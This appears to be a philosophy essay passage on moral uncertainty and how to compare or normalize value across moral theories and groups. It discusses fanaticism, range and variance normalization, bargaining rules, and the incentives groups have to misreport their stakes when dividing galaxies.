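Kaczmarek and colleagues give their own religious example, called Lives or Souls. You are almost certain that you should give your money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would use it to save one child. The alternative is the Against Hell Foundation, which has a good record of converting people to a religion you hardly believe in. If that religion is true, each convert escapes eternal damnation.

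Suppose your credence in the religion is 0.1%, and on that religion saving a soul is worth as much as saving a billion lives. A donation that would save one soul then counts as a million lives in the weighted sum. Giving the same amount to the Against Malaria Foundation would save one life, so the weighted sum favors the donation that would save a soul.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use their bargaining theory to avoid this result. The religious view owns 0.1% of your donation. If you have $5,000 to give, it can spend $5 on conversions, and it has nothing to offer that would persuade the other view to give up the remaining $4,995. Making a soul worth a trillion lives instead of a billion would not change either amount. (If you had to give everything to one charity, their first version would leave the religion a 0.1% chance of winning the draw, and their second would simply choose the Against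 Malaria Foundation.)

This is a sensible answer when the credence is tiny. But if your credence in the religion were 40%, the Against Hell Foundation would get $2,000 whether a soul were worth two lives or a billion, and a difference that large seems relevant. Bargaining also isn't completely immune to fanaticism, since a view with tiny weight can still get everything if the fallback is unfavourable enough.

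### Should a tiny weight ever decide?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. There are about 10^19 insects, more than a billion for every human, so even a very small chance that they can suffer outweighs her other concerns. She devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to helping them, though she believes that doing so is almost certainly worthless. Many people would say that so small a credence should never determine how someone lives.

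Yet a small credence sometimes seems to deserve a large influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but refuses to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because killing would be so terrible if consequentialism were wrong. Her refusal seems reasonable, and it depends on the same reasoning as Heiyau's project. Anyone who approves of one but condemns the other needs to explain what distinguishes them.

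A strict ban on letting a tiny weight decide would be too strong, because even the smallest weight can tip the balance when the other views are nearly tied, and nobody objects to that. The worry is that a tiny weight could overrule strong opposition. Under range normalization, a view with a weight of 0.1% can overrule the rest only if they lose, on average, less than about a thousandth of their scales. Variance normalization has no such limit, as the case of the rare outcome showed.

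Nick Beckstead has argued that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that it sometimes refuses a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for an arbitrarily larger prize. A 99.9% chance of saving 1,000 lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 99.8% chance of saving a million seems better still. If we keep multiplying the number saved by 1,000 and the chance by 0.999, the chance falls below one in a million after about 14,000 steps. We must either prefer that tiny chance of saving an enormous number to saving one life for certain, or refuse one of the steps, even though each looks like an excellent trade.

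This argument can also support giving influence to unlikely moral theories, but only if more is at stake under those theories than under likelier ones. Someone who denies that values can be compared across theories can accept every step of the argument within a single theory and still reject the conclusion that an unlikely theory should dominate. For those who accept such comparisons, normalizing away differences in stakes is hard to justify, because the main reason for weighing theories instead of following the most likely one was to take stakes into account.

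Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a related objection to equal say, which is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. According to this objection, if one theory implies that little is at stake in a decision and another implies that much more is, it isn't unfair to follow the second, and we misrepresent the first if we pretend it assigns higher stakes. They disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But they think it can still guide us if we want to avoid fanaticism, or if the theories have no true comparison.

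The objection is convincing when one person is weighing the theories alone. But when groups divide galaxies, each value system has supporters, and a division can be unfair to them. Suppose 0.1% of the population holds a linear view on which each galaxy is worth a million times as much as it is on the majority's linear view. On a shared scale, this group would take all 100 galaxies. The other 99.9% could accept that comparison and still object that they have a claim to a share. Their objection is a good reason to limit what the small group can take, but it supports ownership better than it supports range or variance normalization, both of which would leave the small group with nothing.

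## Exaggerating and misreporting stakes

The majority might also ask how anyone knows that a galaxy is worth a million times as much on the small group's view. An amplified linear view ranks every division and every gamble the same way as the ordinary linear view, so the group's choices could not show whether its claim is true. If a rule adds up the numbers that groups report, each group does best to report the largest numbers it can.

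Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, show that this lie requires no knowledge of the other reports. Under a rule that gives each item to whoever reports the highest value for it, someone who reports the maximum allowed value for every item never does worse than by being honest, and sometimes wins an item they would have lost. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, exaggerating can cost money, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. When groups divide galaxies by reported utility, no payment discourages them from exaggerating.

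### What normalization prevents

In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Haris Aziz lists this problem among the reasons for normalizing. If each person's utilities are scaled to add up to 1, someone who multiplies all of theirs by a million changes nothing. Range and variance normalization also cancel any such multiplier. Aziz also sees normalization as a matter of fairness, because without it a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities favours whoever reports the largest ones, and a rule that helps the worst-off person favours whoever reports the smallest. Giving each voter one unit of utility to spread over the options is like giving each voter one vote.

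Aziz also mentions that normalized utilities measure how much of their greatest possible happiness people get, and that we can sometimes read them as probabilities of liking an item. Another reason is technical, and Aziz calls it somewhat "self-serving." Without normalization, computer scientists can rarely prove that a simple rule comes close to the highest possible total.

Such proofs are useful even without comparing utility between people. If a division achieves 80% of the maximum normalized total, no other division can give everyone more than 1.25 times as much utility, because its total would exceed the maximum. This is true whatever units each person uses.

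Aziz claims only that normalization prevents "trivial" manipulation. Groups can still lie about the shape of their utility functions, and no choice of scale removes every opportunity to do so. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) notes that dictatorship is the only efficient rule for allocating items that never rewards a lie.

### Pretending to need 99 galaxies

Suppose two groups of equal size both hold the linear view. If both are honest, every division of the 100 galaxies ties under range and variance normalization. Now suppose one group claims it needs at least 99 galaxies and fewer would be worthless.

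Under range normalization, giving the lying group 99 galaxies raises its reported utility from 0 to 1 and lowers the honest group's utility by 0.99, so the lying group gets 99 galaxies.

Under variance normalization, the lie works by a wider margin. If we count every division equally, only 1% satisfy the lying group's claim, so that group appears to gain 10.05 standard deviations when the claim is met. The honest group loses only 99/28.87 = 3.43 standard deviations. The lie would succeed even if the lying group had a weight of only 26%, whereas under range normalization it would need almost 50%.

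Smaller groups can still gain under range normalization by asking for less. A group with weight w that claims to need m galaxies gets them if w is greater than (1 − w) × m/100. With a weight of 40%, an honest linear group gets nothing against a linear rival, but it can get 66 galaxies by claiming to need exactly that many. With a weight of 20%, it can get 24. Under variance normalization, a group of any size can get nearly everything by making its demand narrow enough. We saw that a group with a weight of 0.35% can take all 100 galaxies if it cares only about a one-in-a-million outcome, or if it can convincingly claim to.

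The group could also tell a much less blatant lie than claiming that 98 galaxies are worthless: it could say it would be completely content with 99. Under range normalization, each of those 99 galaxies is then worth 1/99 to it, slightly more than the 1/100 each is worth to the honest group, so it gets all 99. The false report never differs from the truth by more than 1% of the scale.

The blatant version can backfire if the rival also makes an all-or-nothing claim. Suppose the rival has 51% of the weight and needs 60 of 100 galaxies. Under range normalization, an honest linear group with the other 49% would keep 40. If that group instead claims to need 99, only one of the two claims can be met, and the rival has more weight. The linear group may then lose the other 40 as well, because it has reported that anything less than 99 is worthless to it.

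Hartman and colleagues study how much a liar must know to avoid such risks. If everyone's values for three or more items must add up to the same total, no profitable lie is safe for someone who knows nothing about the other reports. To report a higher value for one item, they must report a lower value for another, which they might then lose. But knowing one rival's report can be enough. Suppose someone values three parcels of galaxies at 40, 30 and 30, and knows that a rival will report 0, 50 and 50. They can't win the second or third parcel, so they can safely put all 100 points on the first. If a third person reports 60 for that parcel, the lie wins it, whereas an honest report of 40 would have lost it. Groups with public doctrines will usually know at least this much about each other.

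Offering a group a gamble could expose a lie about the shape of its utility function, but not a lie about magnitude. A group that really needed 99 galaxies would give up a guaranteed 98 for a 1% chance of 99. A group with linear utility would consider that trade terrible, so it might admit the truth if it thought the offer was real.

### Claims about the worst case

Groups can also lie about outcomes that nobody wants. Suppose the option set includes a disaster, and a linear group thinks the disaster is as far below receiving nothing as 100 galaxies are above it. Its scale is 200 units long, so range normalization makes each galaxy worth 1/200 instead of 1/100. Against a linear rival that considers the disaster no worse than receiving nothing, the group needs two thirds of the weight to win the galaxies, so it would do better to hide how bad it thinks the disaster would be.

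If the groups compare stakes by content, with a galaxy as the common unit, a group gains instead by exaggerating how bad a disaster would be. Suppose the two groups have equal weight, and the rival has a plan for settling space faster that would be worth 50 galaxies to it but carries a 1% risk of disaster. If the first group says the disaster would be as bad as losing 200 galaxies, the risk counts as a loss of 2 galaxies and the plan goes ahead. If it says 10,000, the risk counts as a loss of 100 and the plan is rejected.

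Range normalization prevents a group from gaining an advantage by exaggerating its stakes. A 1% risk of disaster can't count for more than 1% of the group's scale, however terrible the group says the disaster would be, while 50 galaxies are half of its rival's scale. But the method also encourages groups to keep quiet about the outcomes they fear most, which is a serious drawback if others need that information to decide which risks to take.

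### Misreporting under Nash's rule

Nash's bargaining rule does better against the group that pretends to need 99 galaxies. Suppose neither group gets anything without an agreement, and they can agree to a lottery. If the lying group gets 99 galaxies with probability p, and the honest group otherwise gets all 100, the product of their reported gains is

p × (100 − 99p)

This is largest when p is 100/198, or about 0.505. The lying group then expects 99 × 0.505 = 50 galaxies, the same as if it had been honest. If it claims to need m galaxies, where m is any number from 50 to 100, its chance of getting them is 50/m, so it still expects 50.

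Nash's rule produces this result because it guarantees each of two parties at least half of the highest utility it could get according to its own report, as Gómez (2003) describes in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. Half of the honest linear group's maximum is 50 galaxies, so the lying group can't expect more than the other 50. This protection depends on lotteries. Without them, any division that gave the lying group fewer than 99 galaxies would have a product of zero, so the group would get 99.

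The guarantee is worth less to a group with diminishing returns. Suppose the honest group's utility is √y, where y is the number of galaxies it receives. Then 25 galaxies give it half of its maximum utility, so it considers them as good as an even chance of all 100. If both groups are honest, Nash's rule gives it 33.3 galaxies and the linear group 66.7. But if the linear group claims to need 75, it gets 75 for certain.

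The square-root group can lie too. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied how parties misreport when they divide a single good by Nash's rule. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, explains that a party does better under this rule when its opponent is more averse to risk, so each party wants to appear as tolerant of risk as possible. If the rule accepts only reports with constant or diminishing returns, each party does best to claim constant returns, whatever the other party reports. The good is then split equally, so in our example the square-root group gets 50 galaxies instead of 33.3.

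Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie would stick to such reports. If groups can also claim increasing returns, there is no longer a single best lie, and many divisions are stable, in the sense that neither group could gain by changing only its own report. In Gómez's model, the parties toss a coin for everything if their claims are too large to both be met. An efficient division can be stable if both sides like it at least as much as the coin toss. For the linear and square-root groups, any division that gives the square-root group between 25 and 50 galaxies qualifies. If one group can commit to a report first, it can choose its favorite division in this range.

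With several kinds of resources, groups can also misreport the resources' relative value. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) considers an egalitarian rule under which a group gains by understating the value of what it receives and exaggerating the value of what it gives up.

### When everyone misreports

In the cases so far, usually only one group has been lying. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) asks what happens when everyone reports strategically and the rule maximizes the sum of range-normalized utilities. All reports must show that more is better and that returns don't increase. Sobel finds that the parties can end up with the division a market would produce if they all started with equal budgets. More precisely, any "constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium" for their true utilities is a Nash equilibrium of the reporting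 game, which means that no party could gain by changing only its own report. Under some further conditions, these are the only equilibria in which no party randomizes its report.

In such a market, everyone buys what they like best within their budget, and prices adjust until demand matches supply. Suppose the groups are dividing 100 stars and 100 planets. Group A thinks a star is worth three planets, and Group B thinks it is worth two. If both report honestly, range normalization gives A all the stars and B all the planets. B would have preferred half of everything, which it values at 150 planets. In the market, a star costs as much as two planets, so each group can afford 150 planets' worth of resources. A buys 75 stars, and B buys the other 25 and all the planets. B does as well as it would with half of everything, and A does better than it would with half.

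If all 100 galaxies are alike, equal budgets buy each group 50. Under range normalization, honest reports would give the square-root group 25 galaxies and the linear group 75. But the square-root group can protect a share of 50 by claiming that it values 50 galaxies equally and has no use for more, which makes each of them worth 1/50. To take one of them, the linear group would have to report that its own 51st galaxy is worth more than 1/50. Since a group can't report that a later galaxy is worth more than an earlier one, each of the linear group's first 50 would have to be worth at least as much as its 51st, and the total would exceed 1, the top of the scale.

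This defence fails if the rule also accepts all-or-nothing reports. The linear group could again claim to need 99 galaxies, and it would get them. If both groups make that claim, the rule can satisfy only one. A coin toss between them would suit the linear group, which would still expect 50 galaxies on average. The square-root group would value an even chance of 99 galaxies or 1 only as much as a guaranteed 30.

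In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), Sobel found that when two parties can misreport their utilities, the same market outcomes are equilibria under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. If the groups are shrewd enough to reach these equilibria, and all-or-nothing reports are excluded, their choice among these rules may matter less than it seems. They could also get the same result without lying by dividing the resources equally and then trading.

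### Insincere rankings

The Borda rule ignores magnitudes, so groups can't gain by exaggerating them, but they can still gain by ranking options insincerely. Suppose the five theories in the military commander's case belong to five groups of officers, with votes in proportion to the original credences. Counting one point for each plan ranked below, MacAskill and colleagues calculate that plan A wins with 27 points to B's 26. The smallest group, which has one of the 16 votes, ranks the plans C, D, B, A. If it pretends that B is its favourite, B gains two points and wins with 28, so the group gets its third choice instead of its last.

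If one of two equally weighted linear groups falsely claims to need 99 galaxies, the lie fails badly under the Borda rule. The group's reported ranking places every smaller share equally low, so it barely counts against giving the group nothing. Giving it nothing scores 98 points in total, while giving it 99 galaxies scores only 1. If the group instead claims to be content with 99, giving it 99 still scores 1, but no other division scores more than 0, so it gets 99.

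Hartman and colleagues find that in elections using the Borda rule, or another method that awards points for each place in a ranking, a voter usually needs a lot of information to rank insincerely without risk. With 100 voters and five candidates, no profitable lie is safe for a voter who knows fewer than 19 of the other votes, but knowing 51 can be enough. For example, if those votes show that the voter's least favourite candidate can't win, the voter can safely move that candidate up a place, which lowers the score of the second-worst candidate. The guarantee against safe lies weakens as the number of candidates grows, and it offers no protection when a few groups choose between 101 divisions.

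### Lying theories and changing values

MacAskill and colleagues point out that misreporting can't arise when one person weighs several moral theories, because that person already knows how each theory values the options.

Even a method that imagines negotiations can avoid the problem. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but we can stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't. Newberry and Ord point out that we could rule out misrepresentation with a similar stipulation.

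A person can still deceive herself. Theories rarely come with exact numbers, and someone who enjoys meat may find the theory condemning it most plausible in its mildest form.

Even honest reports don't fully solve the problem among groups, because people's values can change in response to incentives. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which came under intense pressure from the US government to give up polygamy. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Forethought also expects that people may one day upload their minds and modify themselves.

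A linear group could then change its values so that it cared only about getting at least 99 galaxies. Its report would be true, and it would pass any test that used gambles. By its old standards, the change would be well worth making if it won 99 galaxies and still filled them with happy lives. But if its rival did the same, a coin toss would have to decide between them, and both would have values they had adopted only to win.

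The groups could agree to use the values they held before anyone knew the rule. This would remove the incentive, but it would also ignore people who later changed their minds for good reasons. The groups might also disagree about which date to use. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, some might be satisfied with goods that soon lose value to them as they get more. Once those people are very rich, each further gain may matter as much as the last, making them much harder to satisfy.

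If each group owns a share in proportion to its number of supporters, it can't increase that share by changing how it values galaxies. It could still do so by gaining supporters, and if people can copy uploaded minds, it might be able to create as many supporters as it likes.

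## Whether any normalization is more than a convention

A group may claim that a galaxy is worth a million times as much on its view as on a rival's. This claim could be false, but it could also be neither true nor false, if no fact determines how to convert value on one view into value on the other. In that case the group isn't exaggerating its stakes, because there is no true figure to compare its claim with. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the normalization.

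### Three aims

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three aims a normalization might have. It might describe how value systems really compare. It might give the rescaling we should use for a decision, even if the systems' true comparison is different. Or it might put systems on a common scale when they have no true comparison.

They illustrate this with three reasons for putting different people's preferences on the same 0-to-1 scale. One could hold that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good for them, and their worst equally bad. One could accept that some people have far stronger preferences than others, but scale those preferences down so that a "utility monster" doesn't dictate every social choice. Or one could deny that there is any fact about whose preferences are stronger, and use the scale only to reach an equitable agreement.

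Which objections count against a normalization depends on what it is meant to do. If it is meant to describe true comparisons between theories, it must fit the comparisons we are already confident about, and it can't depend on facts that have nothing to do with value. Range normalization fails the second requirement if we recompute the scale whenever astronomers find more galaxies, because finding galaxies can't show that a life matters less on one theory relative to another. Variance normalization has a similar problem even if each person's prior is fixed, because two people with different priors would get different exchange rates between the same two theories, and at most one of those rates could be true.

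A fairness policy doesn't have to pass these tests, because a rule for sharing can reasonably depend on how much there is to share. But its defenders must explain why fairness should override the true stakes.

If there is no true comparison between value systems, nobody can object that a scale gets the stakes wrong, but they can object that another scale would do as well. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, considers it ad hoc to ignore a real incomparability and compare theories by some convenient rule. A person choosing alone might accept this and conclude that neither option is better. But when groups have galaxies to divide, leaving them undivided is also an outcome, and it will suit some groups better than others.

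A scale can also be useful without being true. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* calls normalization a "trick of the trade" for proving guarantees. *Quantifying Inefficiency* uses its frontier scale to study the common method of letting people choose items in random order. It finds that no other method that uses only rankings and never rewards lying has a worst-case loss more than 28% below that of random order. This percentage depends on the scale, which is acceptable when comparing allocation methods. But a scale's usefulness for such comparisons gives no group a reason to give up galaxies.

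### What the axioms settle

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, points out that when everything is exactly symmetric, all the known methods of normalizing each system separately give the same answer. Two linear views dividing 100 galaxies are symmetric in this way, so k is 1. These methods disagree when utility functions have different shapes, and their defenders then appeal to axioms.

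Many of the rules have a theorem in their favour. For each of several lists of axioms, range normalization is the only rule that satisfies the whole list. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) adds a list of six for parties who also disagree about probabilities, and these axioms lead to adding up the 0-to-1 utilities and averaging the parties' probabilities. Other lists single out variance normalization, Nash's product or the Borda rule. Anyone who rejects a rule has to give up at least one of the axioms behind it, but the theorem doesn't show whether those axioms are right.

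Two lists can be very similar and still lead to different results. Peitler and Schlag start with three requirements: the final ranking must order gambles by expected utility, respect unanimous preferences and ignore names. They show that no rule can also meet both of these conditions, which they find in Arrow's work:

- Preferences about unavailable options must not affect the ranking of the available ones.
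- Removing an available option must not change how the others compare.

If we suitably weaken the condition about removing options, the only possible rule is range normalization over the options now available. If we instead weaken the condition about unavailable options, the only possible rule is range normalization over all possible options. Peitler and Schlag think both conditions ignore useful information. They challenge the condition about removing options with Sen's example of a guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two.

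This choice can decide the division. In an example where a linear view had 80% of the weight and a satiable view had 20%, the satiable view got nothing when the scale covered only the two proposals being considered, but ten galaxies when the scale also covered giving it all 100. Its share therefore depends on which of Arrow's conditions we weaken, and few people will be more certain about which to weaken than about how to divide the galaxies.

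Caradonna and Raines trace the difference between range normalization and Nash's product to the choice of unit. They consider people who choose between lotteries over sums of money and agree on which prize is best and which is worst. If we choose the unit so that everyone's utility rises by the same amount when 1% of the probability moves from the worst prize to the best, adding up utilities gives the same ranking as range normalization. If we instead choose it so that everyone's utility rises by the same amount when the chances of all the better prizes grow by the same proportion, adding up utilities gives the same ranking as Nash's product. The same axioms support adding up utilities whichever of these units we choose.

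### Armstrong's list of conditions

*Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* sets out further conditions for rules that normalize each system separately. Symmetry requires that relabelling the options makes no difference. Reflection requires a system and its exact opposite to get the same scale factor. Cloning indifference requires that adding a duplicate option changes nothing. The irrelevance conditions require that the scale not depend on whether people can make observations that don't matter to any of the systems, such as the colour of a distant star.

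All the rules in the table satisfy symmetry. The options here are complete plans, which specify what to do after each possible observation.

| Rule | Reflection | Clones | Irrelevant observation in every case | Irrelevant observation in some cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean-min | no | no | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |
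| Mean absolute difference | yes | no | no | no |

To see why variance normalization fails the last condition, suppose there are either 100 or 1,000 galaxies, with equal probability. If we count all plans equally, the all-or-nothing view needs a weight of 10.1% to get its 60 galaxies from the linear view. Now suppose that if there are 1,000, the parties will see whether a certain star looks red or blue, with equal probability. Nobody cares about the colour, but a plan can now divide the galaxies one way for red and another way for blue. High and low shares partly cancel out within a plan, so utilities vary less between plans. This affects the linear view more, because most of its variance comes from the 1,000-galaxy case. The all-or-nothing view now needs a weight of 13.1%. Under range normalization, it needs 9.8% with or without the star.

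This apparently serious defect is easy to repair. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a version that averages the variance over separate decisions instead of computing it over whole plans. Splitting one decision into a red half and a blue half leaves that average unchanged. A measure over the options corrects for clones. With both repairs, variance normalization meets every condition in the table, so those conditions no longer give a reason to prefer range normalization.

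Symmetry is disputable because it conflicts with full independence of irrelevant alternatives. One commenter on the post would rather give up symmetry, because real outcomes differ in how achievable they are. Keeping symmetry would let someone rig the comparison by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under one theory and almost neutral under another.

Even someone who accepts the whole list may prefer a rule that doesn't satisfy it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* ranks range normalization best on formal properties, but its author is most drawn to max-mean because they see an agent's job as moving the world from a random outcome to the best one.

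### Is Euclidean distance a reason or a taste?

The argument from distance has the same problem. Squaring the differences between options leads to normalizing by variance, but raising them to another power would give a different rule. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that only "mathematical taste" might favour one of them.

If we use cubes instead of squares and again count every division of the 100 galaxies equally, the all-or-nothing view needs a weight of 48.5% instead of 50.5%. At equal weights, it therefore gets 60 galaxies instead of none. Well-behaved geometry is a poor reason to deny a group its whole project, so anyone who wants to keep the squares has to rely on the argument from voting power.

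### Riedener's constructivism

On Riedener's constructivist account, some comparisons between theories are true because a person reasoning well about her own uncertainty would arrive at them. Their truth does not depend on a universal scale that exists whether or not anyone is uncertain.

On this view, a claim that more is at stake on one theory than on another is a claim about which options are better given one's uncertainty. Some of these judgements seem clear. Suppose someone has 99% credence that all welfare counts and 1% that only human welfare does. She can let a million animals live happily while one person suffers a hangnail, or spare the person and let the animals live in agony. Surely she should choose the first option. My Favourite Theory gives the same answer without comparing stakes across theories, so Riedener needs a further premise, that judgements under moral uncertainty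 obey axioms much like those of expected utility theory. Given that premise, even a few such judgements imply that some comparisons hold.

Riedener suggests three norms for working out which ones:

- **Simplicity:** other things equal, prefer simpler sets of beliefs. Someone unsure whether beauty is valuable as well as pleasure should assume that pleasure is worth the same either way, and not 113.27 times as much if beauty counts.
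- **Conservatism:** when new evidence arrives, change your mind as little as possible.
- **Coherence:** your comparisons should fit your explanation of how you might have been wrong.

For example, someone who has always valued only pleasure might come to suspect that harming people is bad in itself. If she thinks she overlooked this because she mistook it for a mere rule of conduct, she has probably underestimated how bad harm is. If she instead thinks she idolized kindness because she received little of it as a child, she has probably overestimated its value, which leads to a different exchange rate.

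Conservatism might settle the population, N, at which average and total utilitarianism agree on the value of helping one person. Suppose a total utilitarian in a world of 10 billion people starts to take the average view seriously. The smallest change of mind keeps the value of helping one person today the same on both theories, so N is 10 billion. But a total utilitarian in a world of 40 billion would set N at 40 billion. If both had equal credence in the two theories, the first would approve of increasing the population from 10 billion to 40 billion while halving average wellbeing, and the second would not.

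Constructivism may seem to let people choose their own answer. Riedener agrees that the exchange rate should not depend only on what a person happens to believe. If it did, someone with a slight credence in a Nietzschean view, on which it is best for superior people like him to do as they please, could give that view enough weight to decide everything, and nobody could call this unreasonable. Constructivism also makes the rate depend on a person's starting beliefs, but Riedener replies that simplicity and coherence constrain everyone from the start, and that conservatism adds constraints as evidence accumulates. Standard theories of rational belief also leave some freedom in where people start.

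This is a good answer to the objection that any exchange rate is as good as any other. But it still allows two reasonable people with different pasts to have different exchange rates, which is a problem if they have to divide galaxies together. Riedener proposes applying the norms again from the standpoint of society or a neutral decision-maker. If Albert values only pleasure and Lydia also values equality, the simplest assumption is that they agree about pleasure. For the linear and satiable views, the simplest assumption is presumably that the first galaxy is worth the same on both. A satiable group with a weight of 49% then gets nothing, and it will not find simplicity a sufficient reason for that.

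### A scale as a constitution

If there is no exchange rate between their utilities to discover, the groups could still adopt one. People can accept a constitution that sets a term of office at four years without believing that four is the true number. The term binds them because they agreed to it, and on a conventionalist view a utility scale needs no other justification.

Agreeing on a scale is harder than agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. Drivers care far more about all using the same side than about which side it is, but every scale has winners and losers. Suppose the linear and all-or-nothing groups have equal weight, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The all-or-nothing group would rank range normalization first, because it gives the group 60 galaxies for certain, then Nash's rule, then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and last variance normalization, which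 gives it none. The linear group would rank them in the opposite order.

They can't settle the disagreement by applying one of the four rules to the choice between them. Choosing a rule amounts to choosing the division it leads to, so if the scales and the fallback stay the same, each rule selects itself.

The groups may agree more easily before they know how many supporters each will have. Suppose a linear group and a square-root group are each equally likely to have 60% or 40% of the supporters. The table shows each rule's expected value to each group.

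| Rule | Linear group's expected galaxies | Guaranteed galaxies the square-root group would find equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 50 | 25 |
| Range | 66.3 | 29.3 |
| Ownership | 50 | 49.5 |

Both groups prefer range normalization to the Borda rule, so they can reject the Borda rule without comparing their utilities. But the linear group prefers range normalization to ownership, while the square-root group prefers ownership. If they also didn't know which values they would hold, each would have to weigh the value of galaxies on one view against their value on the other, which requires the exchange rate they were trying to avoid.

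Groups can also agree because their beliefs conflict. Suppose two linear groups are each 60% sure of becoming the larger one. Both would rather give all 100 galaxies to the larger group than split them equally, because each expects to get 60. These expectations can't both be right, since they add up to 120 galaxies. Brandl considers it dubious to rely on such agreement, and restricts one of the six axioms to exclude it.

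A neutral official might give some credence to each rule and weigh them against one another. The official would then need a scale for how much is at stake according to each rule. Riedener finds that the method that gives meaning to comparisons between theories is of very limited use at this higher level.

The groups could also postpone the question. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests settling only part of the division now and leaving most of the negotiation until people understand the problem better. That seems wise if dividing the galaxies can wait. But the groups would still need interim shares, and any group that benefited from those shares would have little reason to let the later talks succeed.
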